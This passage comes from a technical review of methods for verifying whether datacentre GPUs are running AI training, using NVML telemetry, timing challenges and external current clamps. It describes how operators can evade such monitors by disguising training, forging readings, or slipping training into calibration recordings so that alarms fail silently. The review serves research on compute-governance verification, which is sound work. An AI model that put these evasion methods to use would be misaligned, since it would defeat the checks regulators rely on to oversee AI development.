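Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, which matches the top row because roughly half of their windows came from training. A verifier at a facility that has promised to run only inference would get a precision near the bottom row.

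A job usually lasts longer than 30 seconds, so a verifier could wait for several windows before acting. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging three windows in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000. The expected number of false alarms among the 990 harmless jobs would then fall from 30 to 0.03, while the detector would still catch 9.7 of the 10 training jobs.

But suppose the 3.06% comes from about 30 jobs whose programs this classifier always misclassifies as training. It would flag all three windows from each job, and it would flag the next thousand too, so the centre would still have 30 false alarms. The published classifier that flagged all of Kimpson's prompt-reading windows made this kind of error, which more data from the same job could not have corrected.

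Real errors are probably a mixture of the two. Neighbouring windows in Rahman and Tajdari's data share half their readings. The useful figure for a centre would be the share of harmless jobs that a given rule flags, broken down by program. Rahman and Tajdari don't report it.

An alarm rule that reacts to any single flagged window has the opposite weakness of raising too many false alarms. If 3.06% of windows are wrongly flagged, independently of one another, 98% of harmless jobs would cause at least one false alarm in an hour of 120 separate windows. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore uses two false-alarm rates, 1% for a five-minute window and 0.1% for a whole run observed over a day. At 0.1% per run, the 990 harmless jobs would cause about one false alarm. That rate comes from simulated inference, though. Other loads with a training-like cycle also trip the detector, according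 to the paper, and would presumably do so all day.

### Scientific programs that resemble training

A few measurements suggest which programs might cause persistent classification errors. Karimi and colleagues compared the power profiles of different fields of science on Summit. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs fell into the same group, which had intensive computing and high power. Power level alone would not separate the two fields, though they may still differ in detail because the group contains several of the 119 classes.

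Some scientific programs also use machine learning. Jain and colleagues describe DeePMD, which uses neural networks to model the forces between atoms, and OpenFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as mixtures of supercomputing and machine learning. They label both "Mixed", but they also give that label to LSMS, a conventional physics program. A chemist who trains a small network as one step of a simulation is training a model, though a treaty would hardly be aimed at that kind of model.

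A classifier may be able to tell similar workloads apart if they are on its training list. Kimpson's classifier, whose training data included non-AI work, raised no alarms during 57 minutes of matrix multiplication, memory-heavy programs and loads designed to be periodic.

### Fine-tuning and the length of a step

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so studies generally count it as training. Rahman and Tajdari's collection has 42 ordinary runs of LoRA fine-tuning. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, all the ordinary training recordings come from existing language models, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or gradient accumulation, which combines the results of several small batches before each update. A classifier trained without examples of disguised training recognised 94–100% of these recordings.

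Detecting fine-tuning is therefore feasible, but a verifier may not want to do it. An agreement that restricts only very large runs would permit most fine-tuning, and the verifier would still have to investigate every correct detection. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* avoids this problem by looking for one dominant run. It treats smaller runs as normal background activity, so its simulated data centre always includes four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs that together use a tenth of the peak power.

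In that simulation, power draw cycles 0.3 to 0.7 times a second during fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 times a second during large training runs. The ranges overlap, so frequency can't always distinguish the two. Power also falls further between busy phases in fine-tuning, by about 80% of the peak compared with 30% in large training runs. That difference might help classify a single job, but the numbers come from an earlier model of how AI affects power grids, and nobody has shown that they hold across real data centres.

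The label also depends on how long a step takes. Every ordinary training recording in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* contains at least one complete weight update, and the researchers adjusted the gradient-accumulation runs to make sure of it. Kimpson likewise counts a five-second window as training only if it includes a complete step, and leaves windows with partial steps out of the detection rates. A run that updated its weights every 20 seconds would have no complete step in any five-second window, so the published detection rates don't apply to it.

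### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder case, and these studies provide almost no evidence on it. In the form developers use for language models, the model generates answers to many problems, a program or another model grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary text generation and can take up most of the run.

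Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs consist of supervised training, on one or several GPUs, and fine-tuning with LoRA. Neither the categories they list nor the three training configurations recorded with the current probe include reinforcement learning.

A job might generate answers for four minutes, update the weights for one minute, and repeat. Each cycle spans ten 30-second windows, eight of which contain only text generation. A perfect window classifier would correctly label those eight "inference". If the verifier then took the most common label, the whole job would pass as inference, even though nobody had disguised the training. The rule that requires three flagged windows in a row suppresses false alarms, but it would also miss this job because the training phase fills only two windows.

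Some training systems generate answers on one set of GPUs and update the model's weights on another. A detector that classified each GPU separately would correctly label the first set as not training, even though the model learns from its output. To recognize that set as part of a training job, the verifier would have to know which GPUs belong to the same job.

### Runs that discard their updates

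Kimpson also recorded runs that went through the steps of full fine-tuning but discarded every update. The model of permitted work flagged every window from these runs, as it did for training that kept its updates.

An engineer might do something similar only to measure how fast a new cluster can train. Flagging that run is correct if an agreement restricts the computation itself, but a false alarm if it restricts only the creation of more capable models. The readings can't be used to distinguish the run from ordinary training, because the GPU does nearly the same work in both. An inspector would have to compare the model's weights before and after the run.

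## Operators who disguise training or falsify the readings

Most of the results so far come from programs whose users had no reason to disguise them. A developer breaking a limit on AI training would want the training to look like other work, and its options for disguising it depend on how much of the machine it controls.

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of adversary:

- **A cloud customer** rents GPUs and chooses what program to run on them. It doesn't control the host's operating system, the hardware or the hypervisor, which is the software that divides a computer among customers. The cloud company collects the readings.
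- **An operator** owns or runs the data centre. It controls all the software on the machines, and the verifier is an outsider such as a regulator.

An operator can disguise training by altering the program until its true readings look like those of another kind of work. The operator can also train in the ordinary way and report false readings. Better classifiers can help against disguised training but not against false readings.

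The two adversaries can overlap, because some cloud customers rent whole computers and install their own operating system, which gives them much of an operator's control.

Regulators care about cloud customers partly because a developer could split a large training run among several providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 paper by Seferis and Fist, who argue that regulators could detect this. That argument depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own GPUs, even when the customer has disguised it.

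### Testing on a disguise left out of training

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round, they looked for weaknesses in the current classifier, wrote training programs to exploit them, and retrained the classifier on the results. In the fifth round, they designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the previous classifier worked.

The main test leaves each family out of the training data in turn, as the hardware test did with GPU types, while the classifier still learns from ordinary runs and the other disguises. (An appendix describes a slightly different version, in which the classifier sees only disguises from the same round and earlier ones.)

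| Disguises in the test | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Families seen in training | 100% |
| Unseen, 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| Unseen, all 20 families | 92.2% on average |
| Unseen, four families that use several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Unseen, hardest family | 42.6% |

Detection rates for the unseen families varied widely around the averages. The classifier caught nine families every time, but its detection rates for five others were below 90%: 87.4%, 87.3%, 80.4%, 59.1% and 42.6%. Those five include both families designed with knowledge of the classifier, one of which had the lowest rate.

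These figures measure recall only, because every run in the test is disguised training. A classifier that labelled everything "training" would score 100%. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how many harmless jobs these particular classifiers flagged, so a verifier can't tell from the detection rates how many false alarms to expect.

It also isn't clear whether the rates count windows or whole runs. If 42.6% is a share of windows and the misses are spread evenly, even the hardest family would be easy to catch over time. In an hour of 120 separate windows, the classifier would flag about 51, compared with about four for a harmless job at the 3.06% false-positive rate found on the full collection. But that family has three versions, and the classifier could also have reached that average by catching one and almost completely missing the other two.

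The 100% figure for familiar disguises also needs some caution. When the classifier was fitted on examples of every disguise, its recall on the full collection was 98.9%, so it missed some windows from training runs. It should have missed none if it caught every familiar disguise and every ordinary training run. The 100% may be measured over whole runs rather than windows, or may include runs used to fit the classifier.

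### The first encounter with a new disguise

Leaving a family of disguises out of the training data makes the test harder, but still easier than detecting a new disguise. Related families often stayed in the training data. Rahman and Tajdari had also added several features in response to particular disguises, so they designed the classifier with knowledge of the omitted family even when it had no examples to train on.

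Their results by round include a more realistic figure, which is how well the existing classifier did when each new set of disguises appeared:

| Round | Families | Classifier fitted to ordinary runs only | Classifier from the previous round | Classifier fitted to other disguises, including the same round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6–96% | none yet | 59–100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
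| 3 | 2 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, single GPU | 3 | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, classifier known | 2 | not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The fourth column shows the results a verifier would get before learning anything about the new disguises. In the third round, a classifier trained on nine families of disguise did no better than one trained on none. It did much better in the fourth round, but the worst result in the fifth was 6%.

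### Whether defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that "defenders are structurally favored", because training needs extra energy and the classifier caught every disguise after it was retrained on examples. They also expect large training runs to be the hardest to hide, because they need many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

The results give some support to the last argument. The four multi-GPU families are adaptations of two single-GPU ones. A classifier trained without any disguised jobs caught the single-GPU originals 52–60% of the time and the multi-GPU versions 72–100% of the time. Spreading the work over several GPUs seems to have made it easier to detect.

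The figure of at least 99.6% is less impressive because the classifier had trained on close relatives of whichever family was left out of its training data. No test used more than one machine, so the expectation about runs on thousands of GPUs is an extrapolation.

The retraining argument is weaker because it depends on the verifier getting labelled examples. In the experiment, the same two people wrote the disguises and trained the classifier, so every successful disguise immediately became training data. A real operator would keep a successful disguise secret, and the verifier would not know it had missed anything. To retrain, it would need an inspection or a whistleblower to reveal the disguise, or researchers of its own to invent the same one first.

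Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. Yet they announce the release of their classifier and invite others to defeat it. Publishing it is a good way to find weaknesses, but anyone relying on that version has to assume the adversary knows it. A regulator could keep its own version secret, though a well-resourced operator could probably build something similar from its own logs.

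Disguising a large training run could still be too expensive to be worthwhile. A disguise that made training ten times slower would stretch a three-month run to two and a half years, unless the developer had ten times as many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari write that the remaining disguises would be uneconomic at the scale of the largest models. That's plausible, but they don't report how much each disguise slowed training, and they leave the overhead of the fifth-round disguises to future work. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the hardest family of disguises is practical for training a large model.

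All the disguises were written in PyTorch, so Rahman and Tajdari did not test an adversary who writes lower-level GPU code. They also expect real evaders to try tactics they haven't thought of. The tests on twenty families of disguises show that a classifier can learn to resist many disguises, but twenty is too few to establish whether classifiers or evaders would prevail over time as both adapt.

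### A correct label for false readings

A reading passes through several layers before it reaches a classifier. Sensors and firmware on the GPU produce it, the driver passes it to NVML, a monitoring program records it, and the network carries it to the verifier. On its own machines, an operator controls every layer from the driver onwards.

If an operator trains a model but sends the verifier readings from an inference server, even a perfect classifier would return "not training", because that is the correct label for those readings. Every accuracy figure in this literature, including those for disguised training, assumes that the readings are true.

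Current hardware doesn't guarantee that. According to Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters even on an H100. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results depend on protection that software alone can't provide, and they list three requirements:

1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get its values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a secure area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware.
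2. **Signed and fresh readings.** The hardware must sign the readings with a key built into it, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. The signature must also cover a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just sent. Otherwise an operator could send old readings with valid signatures.
3. **Verified monitoring software.** The verifier must be able to check that the monitoring program, including the classifier and the code that computes its features, is the approved version. Otherwise an operator could install a classifier that labels everything "inference".

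The requirements depend on one another. For example, if the read path is open to tampering, the hardware may validly sign a false reading.

A verifier could reduce the third requirement by running the classifier on its own computers. The amount of data would be manageable, since nine readings a second come to 777,600 a day per GPU, or about 3 MB at four bytes each. But the verifier would then hold detailed logs of the operator's GPU activity, and the SuperCloud results suggest that such logs can reveal something about a model's architecture. Running the classifier on the operator's machine and sending out only the answer would disclose less, but there would be more software to verify.

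A verifier has to treat missing readings as suspicious, or an operator could switch the monitor off. It also needs a complete list of GPUs, since signed readings from declared chips don't cover any the operator left off the list.

### What attestation covers today

Attestation lets hardware prove to an outsider what software it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, with a chain of signatures leading back to the manufacturer. The "measurement" is a short code calculated from the software, not a reading of power or memory use, and it changes if anyone alters the software.

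This technology is part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data so that the cloud company can't read it. NVIDIA brought the technology to its GPUs with the Hopper generation (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from the process. The current version has 31 claims about each GPU, including:

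- its model and unique identifier
- the versions of its driver and firmware
- whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values
- whether the nonce matches the one that the verifier sent
- whether secure boot and debugging features are on

NVIDIA's GPUs can produce a signed, fresh attestation of their firmware, but it contains no claims about utilization, power or memory use, which are the readings that a classifier needs.

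Attestation might still help indirectly. A verifier that knows the driver and firmware are genuine has some reason to trust the readings as they leave the driver, but it would also have to verify the monitoring program. The Blackwell paper describes how a remote party can combine the GPU's report with a similar one from an Intel processor, which covers the software in a customer's virtual machine. In principle, a monitoring program could run inside a virtual machine that the verifier had approved. But a measurement taken at launch doesn't by itself prove that nothing has changed since, and the paper is about performance, not monitoring.

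There are two reasons to be cautious about such a design. First, outsiders can't fully inspect it, because most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing components are closed, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) notes. Second, Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's system isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, and they cite researchers who broke it at low cost. This matters less to a bank that rents GPUs from a reputable cloud company than to a verifier, who has to consider an operator who owns the building and has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

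### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that sends customers' GPU telemetry to an outside party, NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, the customer installs a monitoring agent on each host, which streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. The service separately checks the GPU's firmware by attestation, once a day or on request, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Customers with Hopper GPUs therefore get telemetry without attestation.

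NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* also puts the integrity check on a separate tab from the graphs of utilization, temperature and power. The guide and the announcement describe attestation of the GPU but not of the agent, which runs on a machine the customer administers. A GPU could pass its daily check while altered software on the host sent false power readings.

This matters more now that NVIDIA is making the service, which it originally described as opt-in, compulsory for some customers. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that cloud providers outside the US that rent out its GPUs would have to use the service (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

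The requirement is meant to prove which chips a customer has and where they are, and the records feed into audits by the US Commerce Department. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's stated purpose as combating "possible smuggling and diversion". Neither report mentions identifying workloads. But the requirement could give a company other than the operator power and utilization logs from many more GPUs. Anyone who wanted to look for training in those logs would first need a way to verify that they were genuine.

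### Checking power at the wall

One way to test a GPU's power readings is to compare them with a meter that doesn't depend on the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale by plugging a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into a smart plug and recording power from both the plug and NVML once a second. The test covered 49 workloads, 36 of them disguised training, and produced 13,571 pairs of readings, almost four hours of data.

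For the 13 workloads without a disguise, including an idle GPU, the best straight-line fit was:

wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W

The typical error was 38 watts. Rahman and Tajdari take the slope of nearly one as confirmation that NVML tracks the GPU's power accurately. This check is reassuring but not very precise. Power supplies waste some of the electricity they draw, so the slope should be slightly above one, and differences in CPU use between workloads could have pushed it either way.

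With the disguised runs included, the slope rose to 1.50 and the typical error rose to 62 watts. Some disguises kept the CPU busy, and NVML doesn't record CPU activity. In those runs, wall power exceeded the GPU's reported power by 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads. A wall-power meter could therefore provide evidence of a disguise even when all the GPU's readings were accurate.

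Rahman and Tajdari write that a system combining wall power with NVML readings will detect evasion that NVML alone misses, but they didn't add wall power to the classifier to test this. A harmless program that uses the CPU heavily could produce the same gap between the two measurements, so combining them might also raise more false alarms.

They didn't test falsified readings either, but the fitted line suggests how large a false reading the wall meter would reveal. If the GPU draws 350 watts and the host reports 150, the line predicts 416 watts at the wall for the true figure and 222 for the reported one. The difference of 194 watts is about five times the typical error, so a verifier would probably notice it, but a reading that was off by only 30 watts would fall within the typical error.

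The comparison can't confirm the other readings, such as memory use. It would also be harder in a data centre, where one meter may cover many GPUs along with their processors and fans. The verifier would also have to trust the meter. The researchers owned the one used in this test, but an operator could tamper with an ordinary smart plug as easily as with a log file.

### Timing the GPU instead of asking it

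Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that a verifier can use without trusting either the host or the GPU. They also consider three easier cases, in which the verifier can trust a secure area on the host, the manufacturer's confidential computing, or the whole host but not the GPU.

Their approach is to send the GPU a calculation and time the answer. A host can report any power figure it likes, but it can't return the right answer before something has done the calculation. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. They tried four kinds of calculation:

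| Test | What the GPU has to do | What it mainly occupies | GPU tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until a scrambled output falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 |
| Delay function | Square a large number repeatedly, each step using the last result | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Tensor cores | H100 |
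| Memory residency | Process data that the verifier stored in GPU memory earlier | Memory | H100 |

For the first three, the verifier sets a minimum rate λ at which the GPU must complete rounds. It averages the times of many rounds and, if the average exceeds 1/λ, rejects the claim that the GPU is meeting the rate. For example, if λ is 0.2 rounds per second, the limit is five seconds.

Proof of work needs many rounds because the time to find a solution depends partly on luck. Solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of 100 times still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. A verifier would need roughly 100 rounds to notice a 20% slowdown with reasonable confidence. Times for the delay function vary much less.

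The researchers ran language models on the same GPU to see whether the tests would reveal them. Response times rose, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But continuously running proof of work, the delay function or the matrix puzzle used extra power and slowed the language model.

The memory test avoids most of that overhead by running only at random moments, up to two minutes apart. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later requests a calculation that needs it. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. This added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to distinguish the two cases easily. When the team loaded a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, part of the random data no longer fitted on the GPU, and the test detected the delay.

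Monfared and colleagues report that the memory test causes almost no slowdown, but it would leave only 20 GB of an H100's 80 GB for legitimate work. That is enough for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, but not for a 70-billion-parameter one. The test would be most practical on GPUs that an operator has declared idle or promised to use only for small models.

None of the experiments included training, and the language models were all running inference, so the tests can show that a GPU is busy or that something is using its memory, but not what kind of work it is doing. They could support a rule against using certain GPUs at all, but they can't replace a classifier where inference is allowed and training isn't. Monfared and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to future work and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections.

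An operator could also have another GPU do the calculation. The researchers propose using small rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that produced an answer, but two GPUs of the same model round in the same way. The researchers consider this limitation acceptable for their purposes. A verifier who needed to know what one particular H100 was doing would also have to know whether the operator had a spare H100 that could produce the answer instead.

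## Current sensors outside the operator's control

A verifier can avoid relying on the host's readings by measuring the electric current flowing into the GPU. Two studies from 2026 did this with a clamp around the supply cable of an H200. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp built a classifier to recognise training from the current. Kimpson instead checked whether the GPU was doing anything its operator had not declared. Both methods detected nearly all the training in most of their tests. However, classifiers built from one study's recordings disagreed with each other when applied to the other study's recordings.

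### How the clamp works

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a winding without an iron core that bends into a loop around a cable. As IEEE's *Rogowski Coils (rcs)* explains, a changing current in the cable produces a voltage in the coil:

E = M × (dI/dt)

E is the voltage, M is a constant that depends on the coil's dimensions, and dI/dt is how quickly the current changes. Electronics add up the voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. The coil has no electrical contact with the cable, so an inspector can fit it without interrupting the supply, and the measurement uses no software on the host.

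Gargiulo and Kulp put the coil around all the positive wires of the GPU's supply cable. The return wires have to stay outside the coil because they carry the same current in the opposite direction, and the two magnetic fields would cancel.

A steady current, however large, produces no voltage in the coil. The probe in both studies responds only to changes faster than about 34 Hz. If it behaves like a simple filter, a jump from 20 to 50 amps would fade almost completely from its output within 20 milliseconds. On a 12-volt cable, those currents correspond to 240 and 600 watts, but the probe's output would be the same at either steady level. A verifier who relies on it therefore cannot measure average power or total energy. The probe also doesn't measure current that the GPU draws through its motherboard slot.

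The clamp gives one signal instead of the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used, and it does not directly measure memory use, temperature, clock speed or PCIe traffic. But it samples much faster, producing about 49 million numbers in five seconds, compared with 45 from nine signals read once a second.

The main advantage of external sensors is security. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can add them to chips already in use and can choose ones designed for security and made by suppliers it trusts, neither of which is possible with monitoring built into the operator's own chips. They caution that dedicated security devices also have a poor record, but expect the problems to be less severe. The operator can still change the current by changing what the GPU does, but can't simply send the verifier a false reading.

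### Recognising training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp trained and tested their classifier on 930 ordinary five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, with ten recordings of each configuration.

The researchers reduced each recording to 30 features, none of which depends on the overall strength of the signal. Twenty-two describe which frequencies the signal contains. The other eight describe slower changes, such as how much of the time the GPU is quiet and how often it switches between quiet and active. To compute these eight, they measured the size of the fluctuations in each two-millisecond slice and tracked how it rose and fell.

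The classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one in the NVML study. The researchers kept all recordings of a given language model on the same side of the train-test split, so the test models were new to the classifier. It reached 97% accuracy, with a macro-F1 of 0.955, compared with 55% accuracy for always answering "training".

The inference examples all resembled prefill, and none included text generation. This made the test harder in one way, because prefill is the part of inference most like training, and each model used the same batch size for training and inference. But the 97% result doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a chatbot that mostly generates text.

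Gargiulo and Kulp also tested the classifier on 680 recordings of disguised training, leaving each of four kinds of disguise out of the training data in turn:

| Disguise left out of training | Share of training detected |
|---|---|
| Three of the four kinds | At least 99% |
| The fourth kind | 48–88% |
| The fourth kind, with an added rule | At least 98% |

The 48–88% range is a 95% confidence interval for the average over the 17 models, so detection on individual models could fall outside it. The disguise itself seems to have been the main difficulty. When the classifier had examples of the fourth kind from other models, it detected 86–100%.

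The added rule checks for the brief dip in current that a weight update leaves. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote it specifically for the fourth disguise, so the 98% doesn't show how well the method would handle a disguise they hadn't studied. They also chose its threshold so that it would cause no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it caused some when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

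Disguising the training cut its speed by between 28% and 69% on the four models with published figures. At the upper end, a run would take more than three times as long. That would deter many developers, but the researchers describe their disguises as a first look at the problem, and a determined operator might find ones that slow training less.

### Checking only the declared work

Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubted that a verifier could reliably separate training from inference using power draw and similar measurements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they suggest that an operator might make training look like inference by running it 20% slower, a cost that a government could afford. They propose a different check:

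1. An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code and confirms that the chips are doing approved work, such as inference with a particular model.
2. While the approved work runs, the inspector records the chips' power draw or other physical measurements.
3. After that, the inspector watches only the measurements, and asks to see the code again if they depart from the recording.

Hidden training is harder to disguise when the verifier compares a job's measurements with its declared work, because the training must resemble that work, not just differ from ordinary training. The verifier also doesn't need to predict which disguise an operator will use.

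Kimpson tested this check on 23.4 hours of current recorded from an H200, and found no earlier test that used external sensors. The declared work was generating text with a small language model, reading prompts with it, and leaving the GPU idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on 680 five-second windows of this work. Another 340 windows, half text generation and half idle, were used to set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceeded.

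The model learned from no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways.

Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor on recordings from a separate day. It scored a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

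Three seconds is about as fast as the alarm rule allows, so a window must have looked unusual even when it contained only about a second of training. The median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. The test day had 28.5 minutes of text generation and no prompt reading. The monitor raised no alarms during the text generation, but with so little data the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. If every GPU caused one false alarm in 8.35 idle hours, a centre with 1,000 idle GPUs would have about 120 an hour.

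The gap between declared and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score from the hidden run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the calibration recordings, the threshold rose as high as 0.641. Apart from the 188 episodes, the disguised runs came from recordings used during development, so they are weaker evidence than a fully held-out test.

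For comparison, Kimpson fitted an ordinary classifier to labelled recordings from the same GPU, including examples of training. The classifier also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of text generation, while the declared-work check raised none. This difference is too small to show that the check is more accurate. The check's clearer advantage is that the verifier can build it without examples of training.

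### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on reference recordings of declared work. The model learns what declared work looks like from some of these recordings, and others are used to set the threshold. If a workload is missing, the result depends on whether it is missing from the training recordings, the threshold recordings, or both.

If a declared workload is missing from both, it triggers an alarm whenever it runs, as prompt reading did when Kimpson left it out. Kimpson calls this a "loud failure" because the verifier can see that something is wrong.

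The failure is silent if the workload is missing from the recordings used to train the model but present in the calibration recordings, as happened with the idle GPU. The threshold must let 95% of the calibration windows pass, so the unfamiliar workload's high scores raise the threshold, and hidden training can then score below it.

| Work that taught the model | Work that set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
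|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompt reading, idle | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes found | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the last case, the threshold rose to 0.786, above the scores of all the hidden training. Prompt reading was missing from both sets and should have caused an obvious failure, but its scores were also below the threshold, so one gap in the reference concealed another.

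An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training during the recording. In Kimpson's experiments, adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the calibration data was enough to hide one disguised run completely. The threshold is set so that 5% of calibration windows exceed it, so once training makes up about 5% of those windows, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. If the training is instead in the recordings used to fit the model, the model learns to treat it as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged any windows from a separate run of full fine-tuning.

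Neither kind of tampering caused extra alarms on declared work, so a verifier couldn't detect the tampering by watching the monitor. Someone has to witness the recording and make sure that only declared work is running. Kimpson compares this to nuclear warhead inspections that check each warhead against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors access to code to provide this assurance, but they acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running. Inspectors would also need to return whenever the operator made major changes to its work, and each visit could expose commercial or military secrets.

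One visit may not be enough even with an honest operator, because a reference recorded in a single session transferred poorly to other days. The full reference, recorded over several days, did much better. It flagged only five of 850 text-generation windows, and each was the first window of a run. (Some of those runs were part of the reference, which makes the result look better than a fully independent test would.)

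A verifier can also test the monitor by running known training and checking that it raises an alarm. A test with ordinary training would have exposed the silent failure in the table, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, but not the 90 seconds of training in the calibration data. In that case, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. Kimpson therefore recommends that the test training resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

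### What an alarm means

An alarm indicates only that a workload is undeclared, so an operator who started serving a new model without declaring it could trigger the same alarm as one who was training in secret. A higher score doesn't make training a more likely explanation, since ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI computing all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 in Kimpson's tests.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, much as an anomaly is for nuclear inspectors under international safeguards. The operator may have made a mistake or had a legitimate reason to change its work. To find out, the verifier would need evidence other than the current measurements, such as another look at the code.

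The alarm also doesn't show how much undeclared computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, power measurements can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what an A100 could do in the declared number format. Re-running the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced the estimate to 5.9%.

### Classifiers that disagreed on new recordings

Recording a reference on every operator's hardware would be laborious, and a verifier might prefer to train one classifier elsewhere and use it everywhere. The conflicting results on prompt reading described earlier are a warning against that. They came from two classifiers that Kimpson fitted to the recordings of Gargiulo and Kulp, one with examples of disguised training and one without. On Kimpson's own recordings, the two flagged these shares of windows as training:

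| New recordings | Classifier without disguised examples | Classifier with disguised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Text generation | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt reading | 2.4% | 100% |
| Disguised run most like declared work | 0% | 100% |

Both classifiers made errors that would matter to a verifier. The first missed the disguised run entirely. The second detected it, but would also have reported training whenever the declared model processed prompts.

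The mistake on prompt reading is surprising because the original inference recordings consisted entirely of similar work. Both classifiers identified text generation correctly, even though neither was trained on examples of it. Kimpson doesn't identify the cause of the mistake. Disguised examples can't fully explain it, since the classifier that Kimpson fitted to 300 fresh recordings, with no disguised examples, made the same mistake.

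The two classifiers were also imperfect reproductions of the originals. On the original recordings, Kimpson's version of the method reached 90.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.891, well below the published scores. It used fewer features and a lower sampling rate, so some of the disagreement on new recordings may come from these differences.

A simple acceptance test would have missed the problem. Kimpson required each classifier to flag at least 80% of ordinary training and at most 20% of declared inference. The second classifier passed, flagging 16.7% of declared inference, because the recordings contained five times as much text generation as prompt reading. With equal amounts, it would have flagged 50% and failed. A verifier should therefore set a separate limit for each declared workload, especially for a service that mostly reads long documents.

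### From one GPU to a data centre

Each study recorded only one GPU at a time, running small or mid-sized models, so the results don't cover training a large model across many GPUs. Neither study tested its detector against an operator who repeatedly adjusted a disguise to defeat it.

A real declaration would also be much longer than the one Kimpson tested. A company might serve dozens of models, with demand changing through the day, and the reference would have to include each one. The margin between declared and hidden work was already narrow with one small model, and adding more kinds of permitted work could narrow it further. Kimpson did not test how a longer declaration would affect the check's accuracy or the resources it needs.

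The recorder may also have affected the threshold, which was set partly from idle recordings. Kimpson's recorder had no anti-aliasing filter. Aliasing was negligible during training, but on an idle GPU, where the current is small, the false signals it produced could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one.

Keeping errors small might require a sensor on every AI chip. Baker and colleagues note that this could mean producing and installing millions of devices, since NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulation to explore measurement at the scale of a whole facility.

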